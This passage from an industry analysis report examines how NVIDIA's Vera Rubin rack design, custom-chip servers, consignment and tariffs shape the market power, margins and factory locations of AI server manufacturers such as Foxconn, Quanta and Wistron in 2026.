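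Jensen Huang said in January that the new design cut the assembly time for a tray from two hours to five minutes. At that speed, a rack's 18 trays would take an hour and a half. An NVIDIA executive told Fast Company Middle East that a tray has a 95% chance of being right the first time, which means about one tray in each rack would need correcting.

Later figures for the time to assemble a tray range from one minute, given by NVIDIA in August, to 20 minutes, given by Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu, in October. Both could be right if NVIDIA was describing the rate of production. 聯合新聞網's *輝達Vera Rubin NVL72量產機櫃亮相 鴻海組裝、出貨微軟100%自動生產* reports that the automated line finishes one tray every minute, which is possible if each tray takes 20 minutes and 20 are in progress at once. At Liu's figure, building one rack's trays one after another would take six hours.

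Faster assembly does not shorten the test of the complete rack, which now needs more power. Testing 1,000 racks a month for three days each would require 18 to 22 megawatts, compared with 12 to 14 megawatts for Blackwell. Large manufacturers therefore keep one of the advantages they had with the GB200.

### What hyperscalers can still change

Hyperscalers gave the front half of the GB300 tray very different network cards, power modules, drives and management boards. In the new tray, a replacement module has to match the size and connectors of NVIDIA's module. Chu and colleagues report that hyperscalers were redesigning their network processors to fit the space for BlueField-4. Others may use NVIDIA's plain ConnectX-9 network card there because it is cheaper. Amazon has a version of the tray for its own Nitro network cards. CoreWeave and smaller neoclouds, which have fewer engineers for such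 work, are the most likely customers for BlueField-4.

Customers have more freedom outside the tray. They can choose network switches from several suppliers and put power equipment in a separate rack. Meta, for example, may install batteries in its network racks and connect them to the GPU racks. None of this requires changing the GPUs' immediate surroundings, which NVIDIA controls.

NVIDIA also buys the memory for the Vera processors. It can negotiate better prices than most of its customers could, and Chu and colleagues expect this to protect buyers from some of the recent price increases. But the memory is another expensive part that manufacturers no longer select or buy themselves.

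In October 2026 NVIDIA contributed key designs for the rack and compute tray to the Open Compute Project, according to IT-Online's *Nvidia opens Vera Rubin architecture to help scale AI factories* (2026). Facebook's designs had made it easier for large buyers to switch manufacturers, and NVIDIA's contribution could make it easier to switch suppliers of racks, pipes and connectors. It increases competition mainly among NVIDIA's suppliers and partners, because it does not create a competitor to the Rubin GPU.

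The branded makers can also build on NVIDIA's designs. LeMagIT's *GTC 2026* reported in March that NVIDIA was inviting companies such as Dell, HPE and Lenovo to license its rack design and make compatible modules. They could also buy NVIDIA's boards and put their own logo on them.

### The report that NVIDIA would sell finished trays

In November 2025 a report attributed to the investment bank J.P. Morgan said NVIDIA would supply its partners with complete, tested L10 trays with the cooling, memory and network cards installed. With Blackwell, NVIDIA had supplied a board with the GPUs and processors already on it, and its partners had bought or designed the rest. Tom's Hardware's *JP Morgan says Nvidia is gearing up to sell entire AI servers* called the information unofficial and guessed that an L10 tray would account for about 90% of a server's cost.

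The change would move a lot of purchasing to NVIDIA. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Preparing to Sell Full AI Server Systems in 2026* (2025) cites a Taiwanese newspaper's view that NVIDIA, instead of the cloud companies and their ODMs, would buy the cooling parts, chassis and cables. ODMs would still assemble and test racks but would have little left to design.

When an analyst asked about this on Wistron's earnings call that month, the company said it was still doing the work, so the arrangement would have no major impact and was generally positive for its business. This makes sense because Wistron already assembles boards as NVIDIA's contractor and can build the same trays with NVIDIA as the customer. A smaller ODM that buys boards from NVIDIA and builds its own trays has much more to lose.

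The design was still changing in the spring. In March, Wang's *Vera Rubin compute tray design unfinalized as Nvidia pushes supply diversification* reported that NVIDIA was looking for more suppliers. In May, Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* still qualified NVIDIA's plan for finished trays with the word "reportedly".

In late August, NVIDIA presented the first production rack, which Foxconn's subsidiary Ingrasys had assembled on a fully automated line and shipped to Microsoft. Wistron had opened a plant in Texas in July that can ship at L10 or L11. In November, the Taiwanese computer maker ASUS (2026) described its L10 and L11 production of Vera Rubin systems.

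If ASUS makes trays itself, NVIDIA cannot be supplying finished trays to every partner. It may supply some of them, but public accounts of production do not establish who buys the parts or who owns a tray when it leaves the factory. The November report was much more accurate about design, because NVIDIA determines most of what goes into the tray whichever company sells it.

### The three automated assemblers and the smaller makers

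Many companies built Blackwell trays around boards they bought from NVIDIA. In February 2026, Chu and colleagues found that only three companies, Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, could assemble the Vera Rubin tray automatically. A smaller maker could have one of the three build its trays, or it could assemble them itself by hand, which the new design makes much easier. Either way, it could then put the trays into racks on its own.

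ASUS says it has also automated L10 and L11 manufacturing. It lists optical inspection, removal of protective covers, help with positioning modules, and fastening. People may still insert the modules, so its automation could be less complete than that of the line that built Microsoft's rack. Still, the claim suggests that the three large manufacturers' lead was already shrinking by November. Analysts cited by 聯合新聞網 expect Compal, better known for laptops, to start volume production of Vera Rubin servers in early 2027 and enter L10 and L11 work.

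Automation saves little in wages. Even if each of the 18 trays took two hours and labor cost $50 an hour, the labor for a rack would cost $1,800. That is less than 0.04% of the price of a Vera Rubin rack, for which Tom's Hardware reports quotes of $5 million to $7 million. The larger benefits are higher output from the same factory and fewer damaged parts. A small maker with a few dozen racks to build can do so without robots if it can get the boards and pay for them.

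GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* lists 29 companies with products for the Vera Rubin platform, including some that sell storage. ASUS acknowledges that several companies now offer the same rack and says sellers increasingly have to compete on reliable delivery, preparation and support.

Supermicro emphasizes cooling. 聯合新聞網's *Supermicro宣布開始供應NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72機櫃* reports that the company designs and makes everything between the cooling plates and the cooling tower outside the building. It tests each rack with the complete liquid-cooling system and sells groups of 16 racks (1,152 GPUs in total) with matching power, storage and network equipment. These services matter most to a neocloud building its first large data center.

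### AMD's route

AMD also decided it had to design racks. In August 2024 it announced it would buy ZT Systems, a New Jersey company that designed and built servers for hyperscalers, for $4.9 billion. It completed the purchase in March 2025 and agreed in May to sell the manufacturing business to Sanmina, an American contract manufacturer, for up to $3 billion. AMD kept the design engineers at a net price of roughly $1.9 billion.

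If AMD had kept the factories, it would have competed with the ODMs and branded makers that it needed as customers for its GPUs. NVIDIA had avoided this conflict by hiring Foxconn and Wistron as contractors.

AMD's rack, Helios, has 72 GPUs. It is wider than NVIDIA's and follows a format that Meta developed. The extra width makes room for more equipment, but Chu and colleagues warn that signals may have to travel farther across the circuit boards, which weakens them.

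With Helios, AMD leaves more purchasing to the manufacturer. Each rack has about 55 terabytes of LPDDR5 memory, which AMD buys, and another 55 terabytes of DDR5, which the manufacturer buys. At an illustrative price of $10 per gigabyte, the manufacturer's share would cost $550,000. If the price rose 20% between the customer's order and the manufacturer's purchase, that share would cost $110,000 more, which exceeds an ODM's likely margin on a whole GB200 rack.

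The assembler therefore needs a contract that passes memory costs on to the customer. Chu and colleagues expect assemblers to do this or to change their prices. They also assume that AMD pays $8.70 per gigabyte for the memory it does buy, while NVIDIA pays $6.77, because AMD orders less. Even so, in February they estimated that hardware cost per GPU was about 14% to 15% higher for Vera Rubin than for AMD's new generation.

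AMD's approach gives manufacturers more to buy, which has both advantages and drawbacks when memory is scarce. A manufacturer that takes orders for both Helios and Vera Rubin becomes less dependent on NVIDIA, but it doesn't regain control of the rack's basic design, because AMD's engineers make many of the decisions that the manufacturer's engineers might once have made.

### Servers for custom chips

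According to IDC, revenue from accelerated servers without GPUs, mainly those with custom chips, rose 237.6% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, to $27.5 billion. Their share of all accelerated-server revenue rose from about 11% to 24%.

Google's TPU is the oldest of the large custom-chip programs. Google designs the chips with partners such as Broadcom and was connecting them in rack-scale systems before the GB200. Analysts generally identify Celestica, a Canadian contract manufacturer, as a main builder of the servers, and Inventec as a supplier of their boards.

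Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs designs the Trainium chips. Analysts link Wiwynn to Trainium servers more often than any other ODM. In *Computex 2026*, Brown (2026) expected Amazon to increase deliveries of servers with its own chips from the second quarter of the year. The timing fits the jump in IDC's figures, although IDC does not break down the category by customer.

Meta and Microsoft have their own chips, MTIA and Maia, but it is less clear who builds the servers that use them. Brown names both companies as Wiwynn customers, but Wiwynn also makes ordinary servers, so this does not show that it builds the ones with MTIA or Maia chips. Quanta's custom-chip servers were entering volume production in the second quarter, but Brown does not say who they were for.

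These suppliers now face competition from Foxconn, which wants more than 40% of the market for custom-chip servers. Such servers made up only about a tenth of Foxconn's AI server revenue in 2025 and slightly more in early 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *輝達分享與鴻海最新自動化成果 機器人組裝GB300成功率突破95%*. Depending on what the customer wants, Foxconn's work can include modules, cooling, trays and rack integration.

Custom chips appeal to an ODM's engineers mainly because of that variation. Each cloud company has its own chip, network and data centers, so an ODM cannot simply reuse a TPU tray design for Trainium. Wiwynn promotes trays whose components customers can swap without redesigning the rack. TrendForce cites the view that NVIDIA's stricter standards may push cloud companies that want more customization toward their own chips.

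According to Lee (2026), in *Vera Rubin transition gap eases as ASIC, general servers rescue supply chain*, custom-chip servers for Google and Amazon also supported ODMs' revenue as NVIDIA moved from Blackwell to Vera Rubin, before the new racks arrived in volume. Continued shipments of Blackwell racks and ordinary servers helped as well.

### Broadcom's racks and OpenAI's agreement with Foxconn

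Even with a custom chip, the chip supplier may sell the complete rack instead of leaving the rest of the work to the cloud company and its ODM. In December 2025 Broadcom disclosed that the AI company Anthropic had ordered $10 billion of racks with Google's Ironwood TPUs and then placed a further $11 billion order. Broadcom warned investors that complete systems have a lower gross margin than chips because the systems contain many parts it buys from other companies.

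Broadcom's role in such a sale resembles a server brand's, because it takes the order and deals with the customer while a manufacturer assembles the racks. Under IDC's usual definition, the sale would fall outside ODM Direct, so further growth in Broadcom's rack sales could reduce the measured share of direct purchasing.

In October 2025, OpenAI also announced a chip program with Broadcom, which was to supply racks with OpenAI's accelerators. The following month, OpenAI and Foxconn agreed to design server hardware together. Foxconn would make cabling, cooling systems and network equipment in its American plants. In a video for Foxconn (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the purpose was to strengthen supply chains, because demand for important components far exceeded supply.

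According to Observer, the agreement contained no financial obligations and gave OpenAI early access to the systems with an option to buy them. Foxconn could therefore do the design work without ever receiving an order from OpenAI. In October 2026, Liu said he had met Altman and was working toward further cooperation, but the details still needed confirmation.

Joseph Wolff, who runs the small server maker eRacks Systems, told Observer that the rest of the industry may follow if Foxconn and OpenAI settle on a rack design, since component makers "often build to the biggest order". That would give Foxconn some of the influence over standards that NVIDIA has now. But so far the agreement is stronger evidence that Foxconn wants design work than that OpenAI has given it much.

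### Are the ODMs becoming interchangeable?

One reading of these changes is that the ODMs are becoming interchangeable assemblers. NVIDIA specifies the tray and publishes the design, and the final work is fitting modules together and testing them. The danger for the ODMs is low margins. According to the idea known as the "smiling curve", assembly and manufacturing, in the middle of a supply chain, earn the lowest margins. Fortune (2026) reports that Acer's cofounder credits Simon Lin, the chairman of Wistron, with coining the term.

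This reading is mostly right about design for the smaller makers, but it fits the largest ODMs less well because NVIDIA needs their manufacturing knowledge. Foxconn developed the reference rack with NVIDIA, according to Brown, and Liu says it also worked with its customer on the cableless tray. A company that takes part in the design can prepare its factories before its competitors know exactly what they will build.

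The large ODMs are also hard to replace while demand exceeds supply. 聯合新聞網's *緯創搶進 CSP、Neocloud、AI 模型客戶 與緯穎不再徑渭分明* reports that in August Wistron described the AI server market as an oligopoly, said customers had few suppliers to choose from, and was optimistic about prices. Wistron had started to accept cloud companies as customers, a business it had previously left to its subsidiary Wiwynn, because the group did not want to lose a single order. Its confidence suggests that customers could not easily replace it, although Wistron was speaking to investors.

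The more hopeful reading is that custom chips return design work to the ODMs and make them less dependent on NVIDIA. Wiwynn, the best example, reported a gross margin of 7.6% for the first quarter of 2026, while Wistron's had been between 5% and 6% for two years, according to 聯合新聞網's *緯創股東會／董事長林憲銘：AI產業還有10倍成長空間*. 聯合新聞網's *緯穎法說會／2026年雙管齊下、再創高峰 AI營收占比將持續提升* reports that Wiwynn also said a GPU project had lowered its margin in late 2025.

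However, the difference in margins is weak evidence about the value of design, because buying and reselling expensive GPUs lowers a company's percentage margin. In April 2026 Wiwynn began buying memory for some customers as their agent and stopped counting that memory as revenue. Its revenue that month fell 16% from March, although it shipped more racks and its margin improved. TechNews' *券商看好緯穎 ASIC AI 伺服器放量，維持買進、目標價 7,147 元* (2026) cites Goldman Sachs's view that the change would also reduce the money Wiwynn ties up in parts.

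Cloud companies can also be demanding customers. Amazon and Google own their chip designs and have enough orders to train a second manufacturer, a role Foxconn is eager to take. An ODM that moves from NVIDIA racks to custom chips therefore still works for a powerful designer. It gains most by working for several of them, because it can then move some engineers and factory space to other customers' work when one cuts its orders.

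So far, custom chips appear to have spread the ODMs' risks more than they have reduced their dependence on chip designers. GPU servers still bring in more than three times as much revenue as custom-chip servers and account for nearly nine tenths of Foxconn's AI sales. Wistron may also become less confident about prices as manufacturers finish their new plants. A buyer of standard Vera Rubin trays could then move its orders fairly easily, while a cloud company with an unusual tray would have to teach another manufacturer how to build it.

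## Market power in late 2026: shares, margins and locations

Foxconn says it builds about 40% of the world's AI servers, but it keeps very little of their sale price as profit. In the third quarter of 2026 the whole company, which is also Apple's main iPhone assembler, earned NT$77.5 billion (about $2.4 billion) on revenue of NT$3.02 trillion ($91.7 billion), a margin of 2.6%. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that NVIDIA earned $65.3 billion in the quarter to October 25. That was 27 times Foxconn's profit, on revenue about a quarter higher.

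### Concentration at each step

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures market concentration at several steps of AI production with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), mostly using 2025 market shares. American competition agencies consider a market highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800. The table combines Akimitsu's figures with calculations for steps that have only partial data.

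| Step | Largest shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | One supplier, 86% | 7,396 to 7,592 |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Largest of three suppliers, about 57% | 4,174 |
| AI server assembly | Foxconn, about 40% | At least 1,600 |
| NVIDIA rack assembly | Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, 80% to 90% together | At least 2,133 |
| Cloud services | Three companies, 63% together | 1,410 |
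| NVIDIA's direct customers | 14%, 11% and 11% | 438 to about 1,050 |

High-bandwidth memory is the stacked memory beside the processor in an accelerator. The lower figure for accelerators is 86 squared, and the higher one applies if a single competitor has the other 14%. Akimitsu's figure for packaging is also a minimum, because it leaves out the 10% that TSMC doesn't have.

The minimum for racks of NVIDIA chips is based on Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron dividing 80% of the work equally, which they probably don't. In April 2025 Foxconn built about 1,000 of the roughly 1,500 racks that Taiwanese manufacturers shipped, which would give an index of about 5,100.

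Concentration in the assembly of all AI servers is harder to measure because only Foxconn's share is public. If the three largest manufacturers had 40%, 25% and 20%, the index would be at least 1,600 + 625 + 400 = 2,625. The remaining 15% could add at most 225 points.

Those shares add up to 85%, the middle of KGI's range for NVIDIA racks, but Foxconn's 40% refers to AI servers of every kind, so subtracting it from KGI's figure would not give the combined share of Quanta and Wistron in either market. The 40% is probably a share of revenue, or of some narrower group of servers, rather than a share of all AI racks. KGI expects 65,000 to 70,000 NVIDIA racks in 2026, more than 70,000 racks of Google's TPUs, and 40,000 to 50,000 racks of Amazon's Trainium3 chips. To have 40% of that total, Foxconn would have to build at least 70,000 racks, which is as many as all the NVIDIA racks. But Quanta and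 Wistron build many of the NVIDIA racks, and custom chips bring in only about a tenth of Foxconn's AI server revenue.

Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu, is aiming for 45% of the market as early as 2027 and half within about two years, Observer reports. In the example above, a rise from 40% to 50% would add 500 points to the index if Foxconn took five percentage points from each of the next two manufacturers, and 900 if it took all ten from smaller ones.

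Liu expects standard rack designs to favor the leading manufacturers. According to 聯合新聞網's *AI伺服器廠毛利率2026先蹲後跳？* (2026), the DIGITIMES analyst Hsiao agrees and thinks smaller ODMs will find it harder to win orders for large, complex racks. Some smaller ODMs are still entering the market. Pegatron, a Taiwanese manufacturer with a small AI server business, began making GB300 racks in Texas in early 2026 for the cloud companies Together AI and 5C, according to Borecraft's *Pegatron and Wistron see AI server growth lasting past 2026* (2026).

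The last two rows of the table measure server buyers imperfectly. Cloud revenue leaves out Meta, which buys servers mainly for its own services, and NVIDIA's direct customers include companies that buy GPUs for others. Both measures suggest that buyers are much less concentrated than the suppliers of chips, packaging and memory.

### What each step earns

The table compares margins from company reports for 2026. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the product. Operating margin also subtracts the cost of research, sales and administration, and net margin subtracts all other expenses, including taxes.

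| Company or business | Gross margin | Operating margin | Net margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, August to October | 74.8% | – | 56.4% |
| ASE, chip packaging and testing, July to September | 30.6% | 20.0% | – |
| LITEON, power supplies and other parts, July to September | 25.9% | 15.1% | 12.9% |
| Dell, servers, storage and networking, August to October | – | 17% | – |
| ASE, electronics assembly, July to September | 8.3% | – | – |
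| Foxconn, January to March | 6.2% | – | – |
| Foxconn, July to September | – | – | 2.6% |
| Quanta, January to March | 4.8% | – | – |

Most of these figures cover more than AI servers. Foxconn's include iPhones, and Dell's include storage and ordinary servers, so Dell may earn much less than 17% on a large AI order. Dell's margin was 12.4% a year earlier. Observer reports that company-wide operating expenses fell from 12.9% of revenue to 7.5%, so part of the margin increase probably came from spreading fixed costs over more sales.

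NVIDIA has high profit margins but the assemblers do not, although Carpinelli and colleagues attribute high margins to all the main segments of the AI hardware industry. Assembly may well be an oligopoly, in that a few firms do most of the work, but those firms have not been able to charge markups like NVIDIA's.

Mint reports that Liu wants to raise Foxconn's gross margin to about 10% by making more high-value components. LITEON's 25.9% margin (LITEON, 2026) shows why this is attractive. If Foxconn's components earned that margin and the rest of its business stayed at 6.2%, components would have to bring in about a fifth of revenue to reach the 10% target. In 2025, components and other small businesses brought in 7%, according to Outlook Business' *Foxconn Eyes ‘High Double-Digit’ AI Server Growth; Focus on Production Capacity* (2026), although that figure may leave out parts that Foxconn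 puts into its own servers.

Quanta's gross margin has fallen almost continuously as it has sold more AI servers. It fell from 8.58% in the second quarter of 2024 to 6.85% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Borecraft's *AI server ODMs are running into awkward math* (2026). By early 2026 it was 4.78%, partly because of one-time costs for laptop memory.

The main reason for the long decline is the high price of the chips in each complete rack. Morgan Stanley estimated in May that an ODM's gross margin is about 2.7% on a GB300 rack and 1.9% on a Vera Rubin rack (reposted by stock-llm-wiki, 2026). It also expected the dollar value the ODM adds to rise by 35% to 40%. Both can be true only if the price of the rack nearly doubles.

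ODMs can earn more per rack while their margins fall, but their profits grow more slowly than their sales. Quanta's revenue rose 125% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to NT$1.12 trillion, while its earnings per share rose 66%, according to finanzen.at's *Quanta Computer stellte Zahlen zum jüngsten Quartal vor* (2026). If its share count barely changed, its profit per dollar of sales fell by roughly a quarter.

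### Consignment

An ODM's margin also depends on who buys the parts. Under "buy and sell", the trade's term for the alternative to consignment, the ODM buys the GPUs and memory, builds the rack and charges the customer for everything.

An ODM's gross margin depends on who buys the parts, even when its gross profit is the same. Suppose a rack has $3.5 million of parts and the ODM charges $150,000 to assemble it. Labor, electricity and other costs come to $60,000, leaving a gross profit of $90,000. If the ODM buys the parts, its revenue is $3.65 million and its gross margin is 2.5%. If the customer supplies them all, the ODM's revenue is $150,000 and its margin is 60%. If the customer supplies only the GPUs, and those cost $2.5 million, the margin is 7.8%.

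Results from the Taiwanese company ASE (2026) show the same effect in a real business. Its packaging and testing division has a gross margin of 30.6%, while its electronics assembly division, which isn't limited to servers, has a gross margin of 8.3%. Materials account for 27% of revenue in packaging but 82% in assembly. If customers supplied all the materials and ASE's gross profit stayed the same, the margins would be nearly equal, at 42% and 45%.

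Consignment has one financial benefit for the manufacturer, which no longer pays interest on the parts while it waits to be paid. A hyperscaler can usually borrow more cheaply than an ODM, so both companies could be better off if the hyperscaler bought the parts itself and negotiated a lower assembly charge.

In August 2024, Foxconn told investors that consignment was better for its gross margin than buy and sell, DIGITIMES reported. It began taking orders for custom-chip servers on consignment in early 2026. Its finance chief said in May that consignment suits these servers because their chips have no standard market price, according to 聯合新聞網. Some customers for NVIDIA's racks also supply their own parts. Foxconn expects more of them to do so late in a product's life, when supply is steadier, but plans to keep using both methods.

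Quanta was negotiating similar terms, one project at a time. It planned to start with a few projects in the second half of the year, mainly for the GPUs or expensive memory in high-end AI servers.

#### What this does to market shares

Revenue shares become unreliable when some ODMs buy the parts and others receive them on consignment. If two ODMs each build 1,000 of the racks in the example, but only one buys the parts, they do equal work and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index based on racks is 5,000. Based on revenue, the ODM that buys the parts has 96% of the market and the index is about 9,240.

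Smaller differences in who buys the parts can change a ranking. Wistron's revenue was NT$846.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and Quanta's was NT$809.2 billion, according to Brown (2026), in *Taiwan AI Servers*. The gap of about $1.2 billion is what the parts for some 330 racks cost at the price above, so Wistron would have fallen behind Quanta if its customers had bought the parts for 350 racks themselves.

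Consignment could also distort IDC's figures for direct sales. Suppose ODMs sell $60 of every $100 of servers, and customers for a quarter of those ODM sales switch to consignment on the terms in the example. ODM revenue falls to about $45.60, the market shrinks to $85.60, and the ODM share drops from 60% to 53%, even though the factories make as many servers as before.

That is about the size of the actual fall in the ODM Direct share between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, but consignment probably explains little of it. Quanta had not yet started its new projects, and revenue from servers with custom chips, the kind Foxconn had begun to build on consignment, more than tripled in IDC's data over that year. The effect could be larger in the figures for late 2026. DIGITIMES's *台系ODM/EMS 2Q26* (2026) already found that margins at seven Taiwanese manufacturers were moving in different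 directions, partly because of how they buy parts and record revenue.

### NVIDIA's largest direct customers

NVIDIA doesn't name its largest direct customers, but it reports that three accounted for 21%, 17% and 16% of revenue in the quarter to April 2026, or about $17.1 billion, $13.9 billion and $13.1 billion. In the same report, sales to all customers with headquarters in Taiwan were only $12.0 billion, and sales to China and other foreign countries were much lower. All three must therefore have been American companies, so none was Foxconn, Quanta or Wistron.

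Some may have been branded makers such as Dell. Others may have been cloud companies that bought the GPUs themselves and hired an ODM to build the servers, since NVIDIA notes that some direct customers use outside companies to complete their systems. American customers' share of NVIDIA's revenue rose from 58% to 78% in the year to that quarter. More consignment and Dell's growth would both raise that share.

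In the next quarter, the three months to July, NVIDIA (2026) reported only one direct customer above 10% of revenue, at 16%. Over the two quarters together, the three largest customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of revenue. If the largest customer in the April quarter had also been the largest in the July quarter, it would have accounted for about 18% of revenue for the half-year, but no customer exceeded 16%. The customer that bought $17.1 billion of products in the April quarter must therefore have bought less than $9.6 billion in the July quarter, a fall of more than 40%.

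NVIDIA's total revenue rose 18% even though one customer's purchases fell by an amount equal to roughly a tenth of NVIDIA's revenue in the previous quarter. In a shortage, other customers will take whatever a large buyer leaves. An ODM with new factories to fill would find such a drop much harder to absorb.

NVIDIA's three largest direct customers accounted for 14%, 11% and 11% of its revenue in the October quarter, according to Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026). Their combined share was 36%, compared with 54% in April. Revenue may be more concentrated among the companies that ultimately use the chips. NVIDIA says some indirect customers also account for 10% or more of its revenue, and it estimates that one AI developer contributed a "meaningful amount" by renting computing power from NVIDIA's customers.

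### Who can put pressure on whom

#### NVIDIA

NVIDIA first gained power over server makers by deciding who got scarce GPUs. It now also reserves much of the supply of other components. Its commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, and it attributes the latest increase mainly to memory. About $203 billion falls due in its next financial year. A server maker that wants to use another company's accelerator has to find memory and packaging in a market where NVIDIA has already ordered much of the output.

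NVIDIA also helps finance demand for its products. By July it had invested $99 billion in equity in other companies and had promised to rent up to $36 billion of computing power from selected AI cloud companies if they could not find other customers for it. In August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for a data center campus in Ohio, where OpenAI will be the tenant and NVIDIA will supply nearly all the computing hardware.

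These arrangements create large buyers other than the hyperscalers, and neoclouds have mostly bought from brands such as Dell and Supermicro. NVIDIA's financing may therefore affect which server makers get orders, even if NVIDIA never tells a customer where to buy. The financing also exposes NVIDIA to losses if those customers fail.

#### Hyperscalers

The hyperscalers' main advantage is volume, since any ODM that loses one of them as a customer has to replace a great deal of revenue. Fortune (2026) puts the planned 2026 AI spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at about $725 billion. KGI expects capital spending by the five largest American cloud companies, including Oracle, to rise 83% that year.

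Hyperscalers' purchase volume gives them less power over NVIDIA. They accounted for 56% of its data center revenue in the October quarter, down from 69% a year earlier, because sales to everyone else nearly tripled. These shares depend on how NVIDIA classifies its customers. Moving one company into the hyperscale group raised the group's reported revenue for the April quarter from $37.9 billion to $43.1 billion.

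They have still won some concessions. NVIDIA has given certain customers with strong credit ratings more time to pay under large, multi-quarter agreements. Custom chips also let Google and Amazon buy fewer GPUs, and having a credible alternative may get them better terms from NVIDIA on the GPUs they still buy.

#### ODMs

The ODMs offer their customers factory space. 聯合新聞網's *AI 伺服器商機加速發酵 ODM 廠啟動全球大擴產* (2026) reported in July that customers had reserved nearly all of the main ODMs' new AI server capacity for the rest of 2026 and 2027. Lee (2026), in *Wistron sees AI demand widening as Taiwan ODMs gain pricing power*, expected firmer prices and more leverage for a small group of manufacturers.

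Customers might accept higher prices partly because, as Akimitsu's paper explains, an increase in the price of an input raises the cost of the finished product only in proportion to that input's share of total cost. In the earlier example, assembly makes up 4.1% of the rack's price, so doubling the assembly charge would make the rack only 4.1% more expensive. If GPUs make up 70% of the price, a 10% increase in GPU prices would add 7%.

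A $3.65 million rack that loses its value evenly over four years loses $2,500 a day, whether or not it is running. A 60-day delay therefore costs the owner $150,000, as much as the whole assembly charge. A customer in a hurry should care much more about getting a place in the factory than a discount.

The evidence that ODMs have used this advantage is still thin. Most of it comes from the manufacturers themselves, whose reported profits are growing more slowly than their revenue. Investors seem unconvinced. The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Foxconn bullish on outlook but warns about supply chain tightness* (2026) reported in November that Foxconn's shares had risen 4% that year, while the Taiwanese market had risen 49%.

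One reason is that growth requires cash. Foxconn's operations used about $3.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026 even though its profits rose, and it spent another $4.9 billion on factories and equipment. It plans to raise money through loans, ordinary bonds and convertible bonds, which bondholders can exchange for shares. Foxconn's sales are about $1 billion a day, so it needs roughly another $4 billion if its customers take four days longer to pay and it doesn't pay its suppliers later too.

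Dell is in a much better position. Its operations generated $4.46 billion in cash in the three months to October, helped by suppliers that let it pay later. A company that collects from customers before paying suppliers can grow without borrowing, while one that pays first needs more money with every order. The need for this money protects Foxconn and Quanta from small competitors, which can't finance thousands of racks, but it also explains why Foxconn and Quanta are willing to give up revenue by letting customers buy the GPUs.

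#### Competition authorities

Competition authorities have paid more attention to AI models than to the hardware they run on, according to Akimitsu. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products depend on, and considered computing power mainly as a barrier to new developers. The US Federal Trade Commission came closer to examining hardware in 2025, when its study of partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers looked at access to computing power.

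Akimitsu argues that antitrust law cannot reach the most concentrated steps because they are in foreign or state hands, which leaves export controls and industrial policy. This reasonably describes the difficulty an American agency would have with TSMC or with Chinese refiners of rare metals. It doesn't fit accelerators, because NVIDIA is headquartered in California.

A high index doesn't show that a company has broken the law. The 1,800 threshold comes from guidelines for judging mergers, and Foxconn has been gaining share by winning orders. A case against NVIDIA would have to concern its conduct, such as whether it used scarce GPUs to make customers buy its networking equipment. Many people in the industry suspected this in 2024, but nobody has publicly proved it. An agency would have less reason to start with the assemblers, whose charges are only a few percent of a rack's price.

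### Where assembly takes place

The large ODMs still do much of their design, board production and testing in Taiwan, but they are building many of their new rack factories closer to American data centers. Foxconn is adding capacity in Taiwan, Mexico and the United States for every stage of production, from circuit boards to finished racks. Its projects include a $136 million expansion in Mexico and a factory in Texas.

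Quanta is building in California and Tennessee. It expected to open three new plants by the end of 2026 and to double its AI server capacity that year. Wistron and Wiwynn are putting research and testing centers in Zhubei and Kaohsiung, Taiwan, and final assembly in Southeast Asia and North America. Wistron opened its Texas plant in July.

Estimates of how much work has moved vary widely. In March, Hsiao expected 10% to 20% of the supply chain's capacity, or somewhat more, to be in the United States and Mexico during 2026. Between 10% and 20% of the NVIDIA racks in KGI's forecast would be about 125 to 270 racks a week. The same month, Outlook Business reported that Foxconn's largest American AI server plant alone would make nearly 2,000 racks a week in 2026. At that rate, the plant would make nearly 104,000 racks in a year, well above KGI's forecast for NVIDIA racks from all manufacturers.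 Foxconn's figure is more plausible as a rate it hoped to reach late in the year, or as a count that includes other kinds of racks.

Tariffs are one reason for the move. A 10% tariff on an imported rack worth $3.65 million would cost $365,000, more than twice the assembly charge in the earlier example. Even if American workers and buildings doubled that charge, assembling the rack in the United States would save the customer money, provided that the GPUs and other parts entered at a lower rate than the finished rack. If the parts faced the same tariff, moving the last stage of assembly would save very little. A change in the rules can therefore change which location is cheapest, which may be why the ODMs are expanding in several countries.

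NVIDIA's sales to China show that a seller can't always pass a tariff on to its customers. The American government requires the H200 GPUs it has licensed for Chinese customers to be inspected in the United States, where they incur a 25% import tariff. NVIDIA says it has not been able to charge its customers for any of the tariff. The amounts are small, because these shipments made up less than 1% of its data center revenue in the July quarter.

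Manufacturers have reasons besides tariffs to build in North America. Hsiao says customers are asking for American assembly, and Wistron advertises local delivery. A rack that weighs more than a ton and contains liquid-cooling equipment is also easier to deliver and repair from a nearby factory.

China has a much smaller role in the expansion. Quanta made its boards in Shanghai in 2013, and Foxconn still assembles most of its iPhones in China, but the ODMs' main new AI server projects are in Taiwan, Southeast Asia and North America. Chinese brands such as IEIT Systems and Huawei continue to supply their home market.

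New factories in Texas and Mexico do little to reduce dependence on Taiwan for the most important parts. Akimitsu reports that Taiwan produces 92% of the world's most advanced logic chips and that TSMC does 90% of the advanced packaging. In April, Brown listed shortages of TSMC's newest chips, packaging, circuit-board materials and even simple capacitors as the main limits on what the ODMs could ship. A shortage of these parts would delay a rack factory in Texas as well as one in Taiwan.

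## 2022 to December 2026: export controls reach the server makers

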